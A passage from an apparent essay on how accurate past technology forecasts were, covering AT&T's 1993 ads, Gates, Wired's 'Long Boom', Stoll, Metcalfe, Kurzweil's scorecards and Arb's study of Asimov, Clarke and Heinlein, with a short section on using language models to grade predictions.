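| Taken a phone call on your wrist | Yes | 2015 | As shown | Apple |
| Attended a meeting in your bare feet | Yes | 2020 | As shown | Zoom, Microsoft |
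| Studied with someone far away | Yes | 2020 | As shown | Zoom, Google |
| Consulted a doctor at a distance | Yes | 2020 | As shown | Many firms |
| Opened a door with your voice | Partly | – | Such locks exist, but few people have one | – |
| Carried your medical history in your wallet | Partly | – | Hospital databases, often unconnected | Software firms |
| Done business in a language you don't know | Partly | – | Apps and earphones | Apple, Google |
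| Checked out a whole supermarket trolley at once | No | – | Trials | – |

Fourteen of the eighteen technologies AT&T predicted became available, eight of them in roughly the form shown. AT&T was not the main seller of any of them, although its network carries a good deal of the traffic.

The advertisements gave no dates, so their predictions can't be counted as late. Apple's watch went on sale in 2015, 22 years after the 1993 advertisements. If AT&T had promised everything within ten years, about four of its eighteen predictions would have counted as correct, even with the 30% margin that Mullins allowed.

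Most of the errors of form arose because the advertisements put new services on the equipment of the early 1990s. KQED, a San Francisco radio station, points out their use of pay phones, cash machines and fax machines. Commenters on a 2014 forum thread, *We Do, but AT&T Didn't*, noticed that mobile phones hardly appear, even though AT&T was selling them. One suspected that the company wanted to keep every service on terminals it controlled. The British mobile network Orange, which had no phone boxes to protect, predicted better. Geier (2015) describes its mid-1990s commercial, which predicted that people would find it strange that voices had once travelled through wires.

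AT&T also had an advantage over most forecasters. Its predictions came from work already under way at Bell Labs, its research arm, according to WIRED's *25 Years Ago, AT&T Predicted the Future We're Living Now* (2018), which AT&T sponsored. The company therefore knew what engineers could build, but this did little to help it predict who would sell it. Some of the ideas were much older. 9to5Mac's *AT&T predicted the Apple Watch in 1993* (2018) traces the wrist phone to the comic strip *Dick Tracy* in 1946 and to a working prototype in 1952.

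### Gates's wallet PC

In *The Road Ahead*, published in November 1995, Bill Gates described a "wallet PC", a computer small enough for a pocket or purse. It would handle email, faxes and schedules, show weather and share prices, play games and store hundreds of photographs. A satellite receiver would show its owner's position, and a wireless link would connect it to the global network. Quartz calls this a modern smartphone in almost every meaningful respect.

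The wallet PC arrived in much the form that Gates described in 1995, though Quartz mentions no target year. Apple, not Microsoft, introduced the iPhone twelve years later, in 2007. The kind of tablet that Gates promoted in 2002 also came from another company. Gates expected future telephones to look much like those of 1995, which suggests that he did not expect the wallet PC to replace the telephone.

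Gates called video on demand an "obvious development" and expected it to end scheduled television. He was right about the demand, but he expected cable and telephone companies to lead. Netflix, which began by mailing DVDs to customers, started streaming in 2007.

Malcolm Abrams and Harriet Bernstein described this idea before Gates and AT&T did, in their 1989 book *Future Stuff*. Gizmodo's *6 Incredibly Accurate Predictions About TV From 1989* reprints their description of a service called Advanced Broadcatching. Customers would order up to thirty films by telephone and receive them overnight on a computer that doubled as a television. Abrams and Bernstein thought video shops could be out of business by 2000. Blockbuster, the largest American chain, filed for bankruptcy in 2010, too late for the forecast even with a 30% margin on its eleven years.

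Gates's predictions about money were less accurate. *The Road Ahead* describes digital cash moving across the network as easily as information, but DigiCash, the best-known company attempting this, went bankrupt in 1998. People now pay with their phones, but the money usually comes from an ordinary bank account or credit card.

### Wired's "The Long Boom"

The July 1997 cover of Wired, an American technology magazine, promised the whole world 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. Inside, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote that the world's economy could eventually double every dozen years, in a passage reproduced in Wibbels's *Wired Magazine 1997*. That requires growth of about 6% a year. Their 1999 book put the rate at 4% to 6%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year, so it took about 25 years to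 double. At the article's rate, it would have more than quadrupled in that time.

Other forecasts were that humans would reach Mars by 2020 and that Russia would have the foundations of a solid economy by about 2005. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* lists several that are painful to read now, including a "spirit of generosity" in American politics. The list also includes Schwartz and Leyden's forecast that American tax revenue would swell by about 2000 and solve the deficit problem. That one deserves more credit, because the government did run a surplus that year, though it soon disappeared.

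People now share the article mainly for its sidebar of ten "scenario spoilers", developments that could cut the boom short. The list looks so prophetic that Snopes published a fact-check, *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*, confirming that it was genuine. The spoilers include an uncontrollable plague and Russia's decline into a kleptocracy. Belshaw's *WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997* also lists tension between America and China, a halt to European integration, and ecological crises that affect food supplies.

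Karpf's claim that basically all ten spoilers happened is too generous. One of them was that new technologies would turn out to be a bust, and more than five billion people are now online. The spoiler about Russia took little foresight, because Schwartz and Leyden described the country's economy in the same article as "Mafia-style capitalism". A list of ten broad dangers without dates or probabilities would look fairly accurate after most 25-year periods.

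Leyden agrees that all ten appeared in some form but argues that they did not stop the main trends. He cites the growth of the internet from 25 million users to 4 billion, China's rise and the stock market. Karpf objects that people who adjust their old predictions until they look right never learn from them. Leyden's case is good on the spread of the internet but poor on almost everything that was supposed to follow from it. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, more harshly calls the central idea a smug fantasy in which free trade and new technology bring peace and equality to billions. Schwartz's defence, in Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), is that imagining how things go right is much harder than imagining how they go wrong. That may be a good reason to write an optimistic scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely.

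### Stoll's "The Internet? Bah!"

In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer well known for catching a hacker, published an article in Newsweek attacking enthusiasts' claims about the internet. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no computer network would change the way government works. He replied "Uh, sure" to Negroponte's forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the article in full.

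Stoll gave no dates, but his forecast about books failed almost at once, because Amazon opened as an online bookshop in July 1995. His forecast about newspapers took longer to fail. According to Quartz, American print newspaper revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $15 billion by the early 2020s. The largest papers survived by selling subscriptions online.

Later writers have made the article sound worse than it was. The Hustle claims that Stoll predicted the death of the internet after 1996, and Quartz claims that he expected the technology to stop improving in the mid-1990s. The article makes neither prediction, and most of it describes the internet as it was then. Stoll spent fifteen minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it. A candidate in a rich New York county put every policy paper online, but fewer than thirty voters logged in. There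 was also no trustworthy way to send money online.

Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published at about the same time, contains bolder forecasts. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes him as doubting that his telephone would merge with his computer and as writing that video on demand would "remain a dream". Within the year, Gates published the opposite view on video on demand and nearly the opposite on the telephone. Stoll later cheerfully admitted the mistake and explained that he had been responding to the many claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems.

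### Metcalfe's collapse

In a December 1995 column, Robert Metcalfe gave several reasons why the internet would collapse in 1996. One, in the extract kept by Elon University, was that the network was already overloaded at times and flat-rate pricing could not pay for more capacity. Another was that each digital transaction cost 50 cents or more, so there would be little internet commerce, "except, maybe, but probably not, some advertising". Metcalfe was right that payments of a few cents would not catch on, but online shops took credit cards instead, and advertising paid for much else online.

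The column did not define a collapse. In *Was Bob a year too early?*, Bradner (1997) found it hard to imagine the whole internet collapsing because it is a collection of separate networks, though some of them would certainly have serious problems. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, published in April 1997, Metcalfe stood by his story and used a threshold of one "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lose a billion hours. In the worst outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours.

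A gigalapse would have required a far more severe outage in 1996 than it would now. The market research firm IDC estimated eight million active web users in 1995, and all of them would have had to be offline for more than five days. With five billion users, twelve minutes would be enough. A forecaster who kept repeating the prediction would probably have been right eventually, simply because the internet had grown. Metcalfe did renew it, according to an engineer who recalled in an email exchange with Beckman (2022) that he had invited Metcalfe to defend it before an internet standards body in 1998, an invitation Metcalfe declined.

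### Why the sceptics were wrong about the web

Stoll and Metcalfe both knew the internet well, and most of their complaints about it were accurate, but they wrongly treated its faults in 1995 as permanent. Stoll wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, but he ignored how fast the internet was growing. The number of web users had risen from one million to eight million in a year. Something that grows eightfold every year overtakes a rival a thousand times its size in less than four years, though nothing keeps growing that fast for long.

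Metcalfe printed these figures, along with IDC's forecast of more than 200 million web users in 2000, in a March 1996 column that Khare (1996) reposted as *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*. By Quartz's count, about 361 million people were online that year. The market research firm's forecast assumed that growth would slow a lot and was too low, but it was far closer than Metcalfe's own prediction. He agreed with IDC about the long run but expected the internet to collapse first.

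Judging a technology by its current state sometimes works. In the early 1990s many people expected virtual-reality headsets to be common within about ten years. The headsets of the time were heavy and expensive, with blurry pictures that made people sick. A sceptic who dismissed them for these faults would have looked right for the next thirty years, since headsets still have a fairly narrow market. The web had faults too, but Stoll could have seen in 1995 that, unlike virtual reality, it was already attracting large numbers of people, and that each new user gave others more reason to join.

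Stoll was much better on social effects. He complained that everyone online could speak but few people listened, that anonymous users threatened and harassed people, and that nobody filtered out the rubbish. This describes social media fairly well. He also doubted that working from home would replace offices, and for 25 years he was closer to the truth than the enthusiasts. But he was badly wrong about privacy. He expected obscurity and the difficulty of finding information to protect it, which was his usual mistake again, because computers made the information easy to find.

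Some critics avoided this mistake by assuming that the technology would work. In a 1993 radio report for KQED, Peter Jon Shuler described a "digital chain" tying people to their jobs wherever they went, and the forecaster Paul Saffo warned that people who could reach their office at any time might never be able to leave it. These warnings have held up better than Stoll's forecasts.

### Which big developments did forecasters miss?

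Gates foresaw the smartphone in a book for the general public, though accounts of the 1990s often list it among the things that nobody foresaw. Stoll had heard enough about the merging of telephones and computers to deny that it would happen. Most forecasters missed how many other things one device would replace. In the passages from *Future Stuff*, each job has its own machine. A SmarTV records up to 250 shows, a flat screen hangs on the wall, a home computer edits video, and a Video Walkman, which Sony had already introduced, plays films on the move. AT&T showed viewers a different terminal for almost every task. Gizmodo picked its six examples from the book because they were accurate, and the book also promised flying cars and holographic telephones. Even so, the examples show that much of what people admired in the forecasts of 1993 and 1995 was in print by 1989.

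The popular press also described many of the elements of social media. Book and colleagues found predictions that the internet could both connect and disconnect society, and they listed chat and community under separate headings. Stoll described Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board on which anyone could post. Negroponte wrote about the "Daily Me", a personal newspaper that software would assemble for each reader. None of these forecasters combined these elements into the business model of social media, in which users write the material without pay, software chooses what each person sees, and advertisers fund the service.

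Forecasters disagreed about whether a few companies would dominate the internet. *Whither the Internet?*, an essay from about 1995, states that no one owns the internet and counts the lack of central control among its main strengths. But in a mid-1990s article called "The Information Highway From Hell", Jeff Johnson, the chairman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, imagined large companies taking over the internet and filling it with advertising and shopping. *Tomorrow's World* warned a national television audience about "business barons", and Book and colleagues found predictions in the press that people who tried to control the internet would change it.

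It was much harder to predict which companies these would be. The *Tomorrow's World* team predicted they would be banks, while AT&T named itself. When "The Long Boom" appeared in July 1997, Amazon was an online bookshop, and Google and Facebook did not exist. Apple, by Leyden's account, was months from bankruptcy.

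## Scorecards of well-known futurists

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later worked at Google, has published dated predictions since at least 1990. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published around the start of 1999, describes life in 2009 and 2019, among other years. Several people have graded his predictions, with scores ranging from 7% to 94%.

### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil's highest scores come from his own assessments. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an early one, in which he rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded a longer list of 147 predictions for the same year. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, the figure his admirers usually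 quote. When Alex Knapp of Forbes wrote in 2012 that the predictions were mostly inaccurate, Kurzweil replied that Knapp's headline was "itself blatantly inaccurate" and pointed to his own 148-page report. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reposts the reply.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked other people to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on Reddit and on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. According to Armstrong's companion post, nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their marks, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers earned points for good works,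 was harsher, with 30% and 57%.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers. About half of the volunteers' marks were plain "false". They were unanimous on only five predictions, which they all marked false. All five concerned virtual reality, including one that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

The 7% figure comes from a 2022 essay by Dan Luu, a software engineer. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu checked the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could judge were correct, or 7 of 62 if he included some doubtful ones.

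| Judge | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early list | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 report | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

Kurzweil's figures include "essentially correct", and the volunteers' figures include "weakly true".

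Part of the gap comes from differences between the lists of predictions. Kurzweil's 86% covers only his predictions for 2009, but Diamandis supported it with the Wikipedia list, which has about forty predictions for 2019 and only fifteen for 2009. The choice of statements also matters. Luu marked as wrong the prediction that the basic needs of the underclass would be met by 2019, while Armstrong's volunteers gave their highest marks to a statement from the same book that the underclass would still be an issue that year.

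The judges and their rules probably explain more of the difference. The first four rows of the table all grade one book's predictions for 2009, yet the scores range from 94% down to 30%. According to Diamandis, Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that came true a year or two late. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a device common as soon as it is on sale, whatever it costs. Another reader regraded some of the 2009 predictions, requiring every part of each to be right, and got 10% to 20%. That is most of the way down to Luu's figure, with predictions from the same list.

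Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and argued that getting even 30% of predictions right was much better than chance. Readers asked how to calculate the success rate expected by chance for such varied predictions, but nobody had a method.

### Some predictions scored both ways

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this prediction as wrong because only book-sized computers were in use. A scorer who split it into four predictions would mark one of the four as right.

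Kurzweil also predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though nobody had built intelligent roads. Splitting a prediction can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, one mistake is counted four times.

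Kurzweil also wrote that by 2019 computers that could make their own art and music would emerge in all fields of the arts. Luu marked this as wrong too. But Kurzweil made the prediction twenty years ahead, so the 30% margin Mullins allowed would extend the deadline to 2025. By then anyone could have a computer turn a typed sentence into a picture or a song, which makes the prediction correct, or close to it.

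The best defence of Kurzweil's record is that some of his predictions came true late. A reader who reviewed the predictions for 2019 thought that those about hardware and biology had done badly, but that several about software, such as speech recognition and translation, had come true in the last few years and would have been hard to foresee in 1999. A forecaster who expects such things ten years too soon is still worth listening to, even if he would lose all his bets. Luu accepts this in principle but replies that Kurzweil's correct predictions were not the bold ones. They included the continued growth of the world economy and the wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading slowly.

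Not all of Kurzweil's misses can be excused as delays. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, fifteen years later, he had pushed the date back eighteen years, to 2029. He based his original forecast on the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually. According to Luu, it was rising by 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise was not accelerating.

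### Futurists who grade themselves

Other futurists who have graded themselves report that about two thirds of their forecasts were correct. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines gives himself 66% for forecasts about 2025 that he helped make in the 1990s. He adds that Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, reached about 67% in a similar exercise. Hines considers his record not quite as good as Kurzweil's, but he marked another 22% of his forecasts as essentially correct. Counting those as correct, as Kurzweil's 86% does, gives Hines 88%. He appears to have done this review around 2010, in which case he must have judged many of the forecasts by whether they seemed on course.

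Forecasters have one legitimate advantage in judging their own predictions, because they know what they meant. A stranger who misreads a vague prediction will more often turn a hit into a miss than the reverse, because most random statements about the future are false. But such misreadings can hardly explain gaps as large as Kurzweil's. Luu mentions another futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers on the forum Hacker News gave him zero, or one if they were generous.

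### Luu's other futurists

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their mistakes. Apart from Kurzweil, only two of them had made enough specific, checkable predictions to score. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right in *Visions* (1997), based on the half or so of the book that Luu read. The business writer Patrick Dixon got 8 out of 79 right, or 10%, in the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998).

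Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who both wrote bestsellers, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions that were due, and Luu found none that were correct. Fuller expected people to travel by radio, and O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010.

Luu counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it is right as written. Like Mullins, he ignores statements that something "may" happen. He also ignores some predictions that had already come true. Dixon wrote that millions of people would trade directly with each other online, but eBay already had two million users when the book came out.

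Some of the marks seem too harsh. Kaku predicted that by 2020 people would talk to their appliances and the appliances would talk back. Luu calls this good as a general direction but counts it as a miss because Kaku implied it would happen everywhere. Dixon predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast from their bedrooms to tiny audiences. Luu marks this wrong because Dixon drastically underestimated how many people would do it, but most readers would probably call it a hit.

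Other marks are generous. Dixon gets credit for predicting that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, although they did so many years earlier. He also gets credit for predicting that people would back up their files online. His reason was that copying a hard disk would take more than a thousand floppy disks, but portable disks with fifty times the capacity of a floppy were already common.

A more lenient judge might double or triple these scores, but most of the predictions would still be wrong. Long horizons don't excuse Dixon's errors, because many of his dates were only two to seven years away. For example, he predicted that by 2000 a rubbish bin would detect what a family had eaten and order more. He was right that telephone calls would become very cheap, but he concluded that by 2005 most households in rich countries would have several phone numbers, with more lines at home than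 executives had at work when he made the prediction.

### What the better forecasters did

Nobody on the Wikipedia list had done well, so Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. He says that this part of the sample is not independent. It cannot show how common good forecasters are, because he chose these people for their success.

Steve Yegge, a programmer, published a list of predictions about the software industry in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored him at 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, and at seven or eight if getting the direction right is enough. Nine predictions are not many, but Luu says Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him, which makes a lucky streak less likely.

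Luu was also impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public through a court case. In them, Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software and could matter more than any operating system. Luu could not score the memos because they gave no clear dates.

The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his bets. He waits for somebody to say something extreme and then bets against it. In one bet he accepted odds of 100 to 1. In another he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain did not leave until January 31. Picking opponents this well takes judgment, and most of the bets were at even odds. But Caplan's 100% is not comparable with Dixon's 10%, because a person who bets this way, like the critic who would have forecast "no tornado" every day, will hardly ever predict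 a big change before it is nearly certain.

According to Luu, Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subjects in detail and had information that outsiders lacked. When Luu joined Google in 2013, trends that had puzzled him from outside seemed obvious. It should have been clear from the company's data by 2010 that most successful applications would have to be designed for phones first, yet some start-ups were still building websites in 2016 that were unusable on a phone. The better forecasters also examined their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had scored him too generously.

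The futurists tended to apply one big idea to every subject, such as exponential growth for Kurzweil and quantum physics for Kaku. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, partly because he did not consider it a quantum device. Luu recalls that in the late 1990s undergraduates were already learning that growth in computer speed would run into trouble, while several of the futurists assumed it would continue or accelerate.

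Knowing a subject well is not enough to forecast it accurately, however. Steve Ballmer had information as good as Gates's when he ran Microsoft, but he said the iPhone had no chance of gaining a significant market share. In 1982 Kurzweil founded a company to build a typewriter that took dictation. He expected to have one by 1985 but was decades too early. His knowledge of the technology may even have made him more confident.

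### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* takes a more favourable view of futurists, based on a different sample. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to study thoughtful people who had made many predictions about technology but were not famous for being right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked them up, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

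Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its researchers searched these for predictions by hand and with pattern-matching software, dropped those unrelated to technology, and worked with contractors to grade several hundred. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

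Each prediction received a result (right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss) and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Predictions rated 1 were already generally known, those rated 2 had expert agreement, and those rated 3 were speculative but in line with a trend. Those rated 4 went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed, and those rated 5 were "prescient", with no trend to go on.

The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. Karnofsky's hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, while the last column counts those cases as wrong.

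| Writer | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov | Difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke | Difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein | Difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

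Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but many of his correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. In 1949 he wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein contradicted himself about the common cold, predicting in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

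The grading of statements like these is often debatable, and Arb offered five dollars for each correction it accepted. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots, but changed it to ambiguous after a reader argued that Heinlein meant central control and that the prediction was wrong.

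The difficulty ratings are meant to show whether a correct prediction deserves admiration. Harder predictions should come true less often. Heinlein's did, but Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than their predictions as a whole. The numbers are small, so this may be due to chance, or it may be due to hindsight. The top rating is labelled "prescient", which people normally use only for predictions that came true. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, recalls that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. A scorer surprised in this way may well rate the prediction as harder than it was.

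Karnofsky disagreed with some of the ratings. When he drafted his essay, Clarke's prediction about the businessman in Bali had a high difficulty rating. Arb then lowered the rating to 3, although Karnofsky thought the prediction was more impressive than any of Clarke's that still had a 4.

### Asimov's telephone with a screen

One of Asimov's hits for 2014 was a telephone with a screen for seeing the person you call and for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". This describes a smartphone or tablet quite well, and Karnofsky thinks the prediction would have been impressive even if Asimov had made it in 2004.

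Much of Asimov's prediction was commonplace in 1964, though. Kaempffert had already predicted video calls and a kind of fax in 1950. The Bell companies were demonstrating a working picture telephone at the New York World's Fair, and Asimov wrote his predictions after visiting the fair. He could have got the first half right by repeating what the exhibitors were saying. Asimov added the second half, about documents and books, and he deserves credit for it, but perhaps less than the whole prediction seems to deserve today.

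Measuring how much a forecaster added requires knowing what other people expected at the time, and records of that are rare. One reader of Armstrong's results remembered going through *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a high-school student and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies like that would make a very good baseline for Kurzweil. With its difficulty ratings, Arb tried to reconstruct a baseline almost sixty years later, from the memory and reading of people who already knew how things had turned out.

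A hit rate also leaves out developments that Asimov failed to predict. Scientific American's report card on his 1964 predictions notes that he did not foresee the internet. It adds that several of his hopes, such as large solar power stations in deserts, were late for political and economic reasons rather than technical ones.

### Is the record "fine"?

Karnofsky concludes that the three writers did about as well as one would expect of a reasonably thoughtful person making a modest effort. He calls Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. He sees hit rates of 40% to 50% elsewhere too, including in a study of the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. He places Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". In his view, past forecasters were often far too confident, but whether they could say anything useful about the distant future is a separate question.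 He wanted to answer that question because people often dismiss long-range forecasts about AI by saying that all such forecasts fail.

Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly grades predictions too generously. Luu would leave out ambiguous cases but count near misses as misses. Arb put both kinds in one category, so the published totals aren't enough to apply Luu's rule exactly, but each writer's hit rate under it must lie between the two in the table. The rule would lower the scores, but Luu says all three writers would still score well above the futurists in his own sample.

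Luu's more serious objection is to what Arb counted as a prediction. One passage that Arb marked as right is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Another says that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity. A third says that the consequences of pollution will become more apparent. The first two could not have turned out false, and the third only said that an existing trend would continue. He found quite a few such cases but did not count them, so it is hard to tell how far the hit rates would fall without them.

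Luu also objects to the use of the volunteers' marks for Kurzweil. About 12% of all the marks for the 2019 predictions were "true", but that is not the share of predictions the volunteers judged to be true. When Luu averaged the marks for each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

That correction is less damaging than it looks, because averaging pulls marks toward the middle of the scale. A handful of dissenters can turn a "true" into a "weakly true". Similarly, about half of all the marks were "false", but only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) came out as false. Since 24 of the 34 volunteers marked every prediction, 12% is probably close to what a typical volunteer would have given Kurzweil. Luu's complaint is stronger for the 2009 predictions, which had few volunteers, most of whom marked fewer than half of the statements.

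Luu is right that hit rates for vague predictions shouldn't be compared with hit rates for precise ones. Arb warned in its own report that the predictions were usually very vague. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a futurist's particular dated prediction should therefore look at Luu's strict scores, which are bad. Karnofsky's broader claim, that thoughtful people can sometimes describe technology decades ahead, holds in a weaker form. Asimov and Clarke were right too often, and in too much detail, to have been guessing blindly. But calling the futurists' record "fine" implies a standard, and Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark and is relying on his own impression of how hard the predictions were.

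### Scoring with language models

Arb's study took about eight weeks of one person's time, so repeating it for other writers would take a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage tested whether language models could do part of the job. Spicer gave two OpenAI models an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star and asked them to extract its predictions about technology and grade them by Arb's rules.

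The older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, even with its settings adjusted to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The newer one, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a typical run it found 15, compared with Arb's 14. Ten predictions were on both lists, and seven of those had the same grade. The model missed two predictions about fertility, perhaps because it did not classify them as technology predictions, and it probably merged two about space with others.

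Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably be more consistent. Extraction and grading took less of Arb's time than gathering the texts, which took five of the eight weeks. Spicer did not try to automate the gathering or the difficulty ratings. Asimov's article was also an easy case because its predictions were fairly explicit.

Spicer judged the models by their agreement with Arb. They generally graded more harshly than Arb had, so he adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the grades closer. He expects that more examples would raise the agreement to about 90%. A model tuned this way would reproduce the judgment of Arb's scorers, including their view of what counts as a prediction, at a lower cost. With instructions based on Luu's rules, it would presumably give Asimov a lower score for the same article.

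## Studies of hundreds of forecasts at once

Kurzweil and Asimov may not be typical futurists, so several researchers have pooled forecasts from many people and documents. The hit rates they found range from 14% to 76%, largely because they defined success differently.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions about technology and its effects with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Counting predictions still in process was generous, since a prediction without a deadline can stay in that category indefinitely.

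Wise compared experts as a group with everybody else and found that general technical expertise helped slightly at best, and that expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Luu's better forecasters did know their subjects in detail, but he had picked them for their accuracy.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Wired's "The Long Boom" later followed the same pattern. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so expecting no change would have given these writers no obvious advantage.

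### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) describes it as one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technical experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on the list as "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5), as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower, so a forecast that seven judges called "Okay" and one called "Not Yet" would fail. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

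The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated predicted human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two predicted the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, such as transport, health, defence and lifestyle. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with at most about 50% in any other field. His explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which kept the trend going.

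The wording of the forecasts probably explains part of the gap. "Pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify a particular machine or task, whereas the missile defence forecast required a system that was inexpensive and reasonably effective. The judges also disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their 45% success rate justified. They wrote that at least one responsible person thought each of their 100 innovations very likely, and that they themselves probably shared this view in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the list to come true. He rejects a milder reading, in which they agreed only that most of the innovations had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money "give or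 take a factor of five". That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the main 100 more than 83%. It is harder to judge whether 45% also shows a lack of skill, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

### Mullins's 435 checked forecasts

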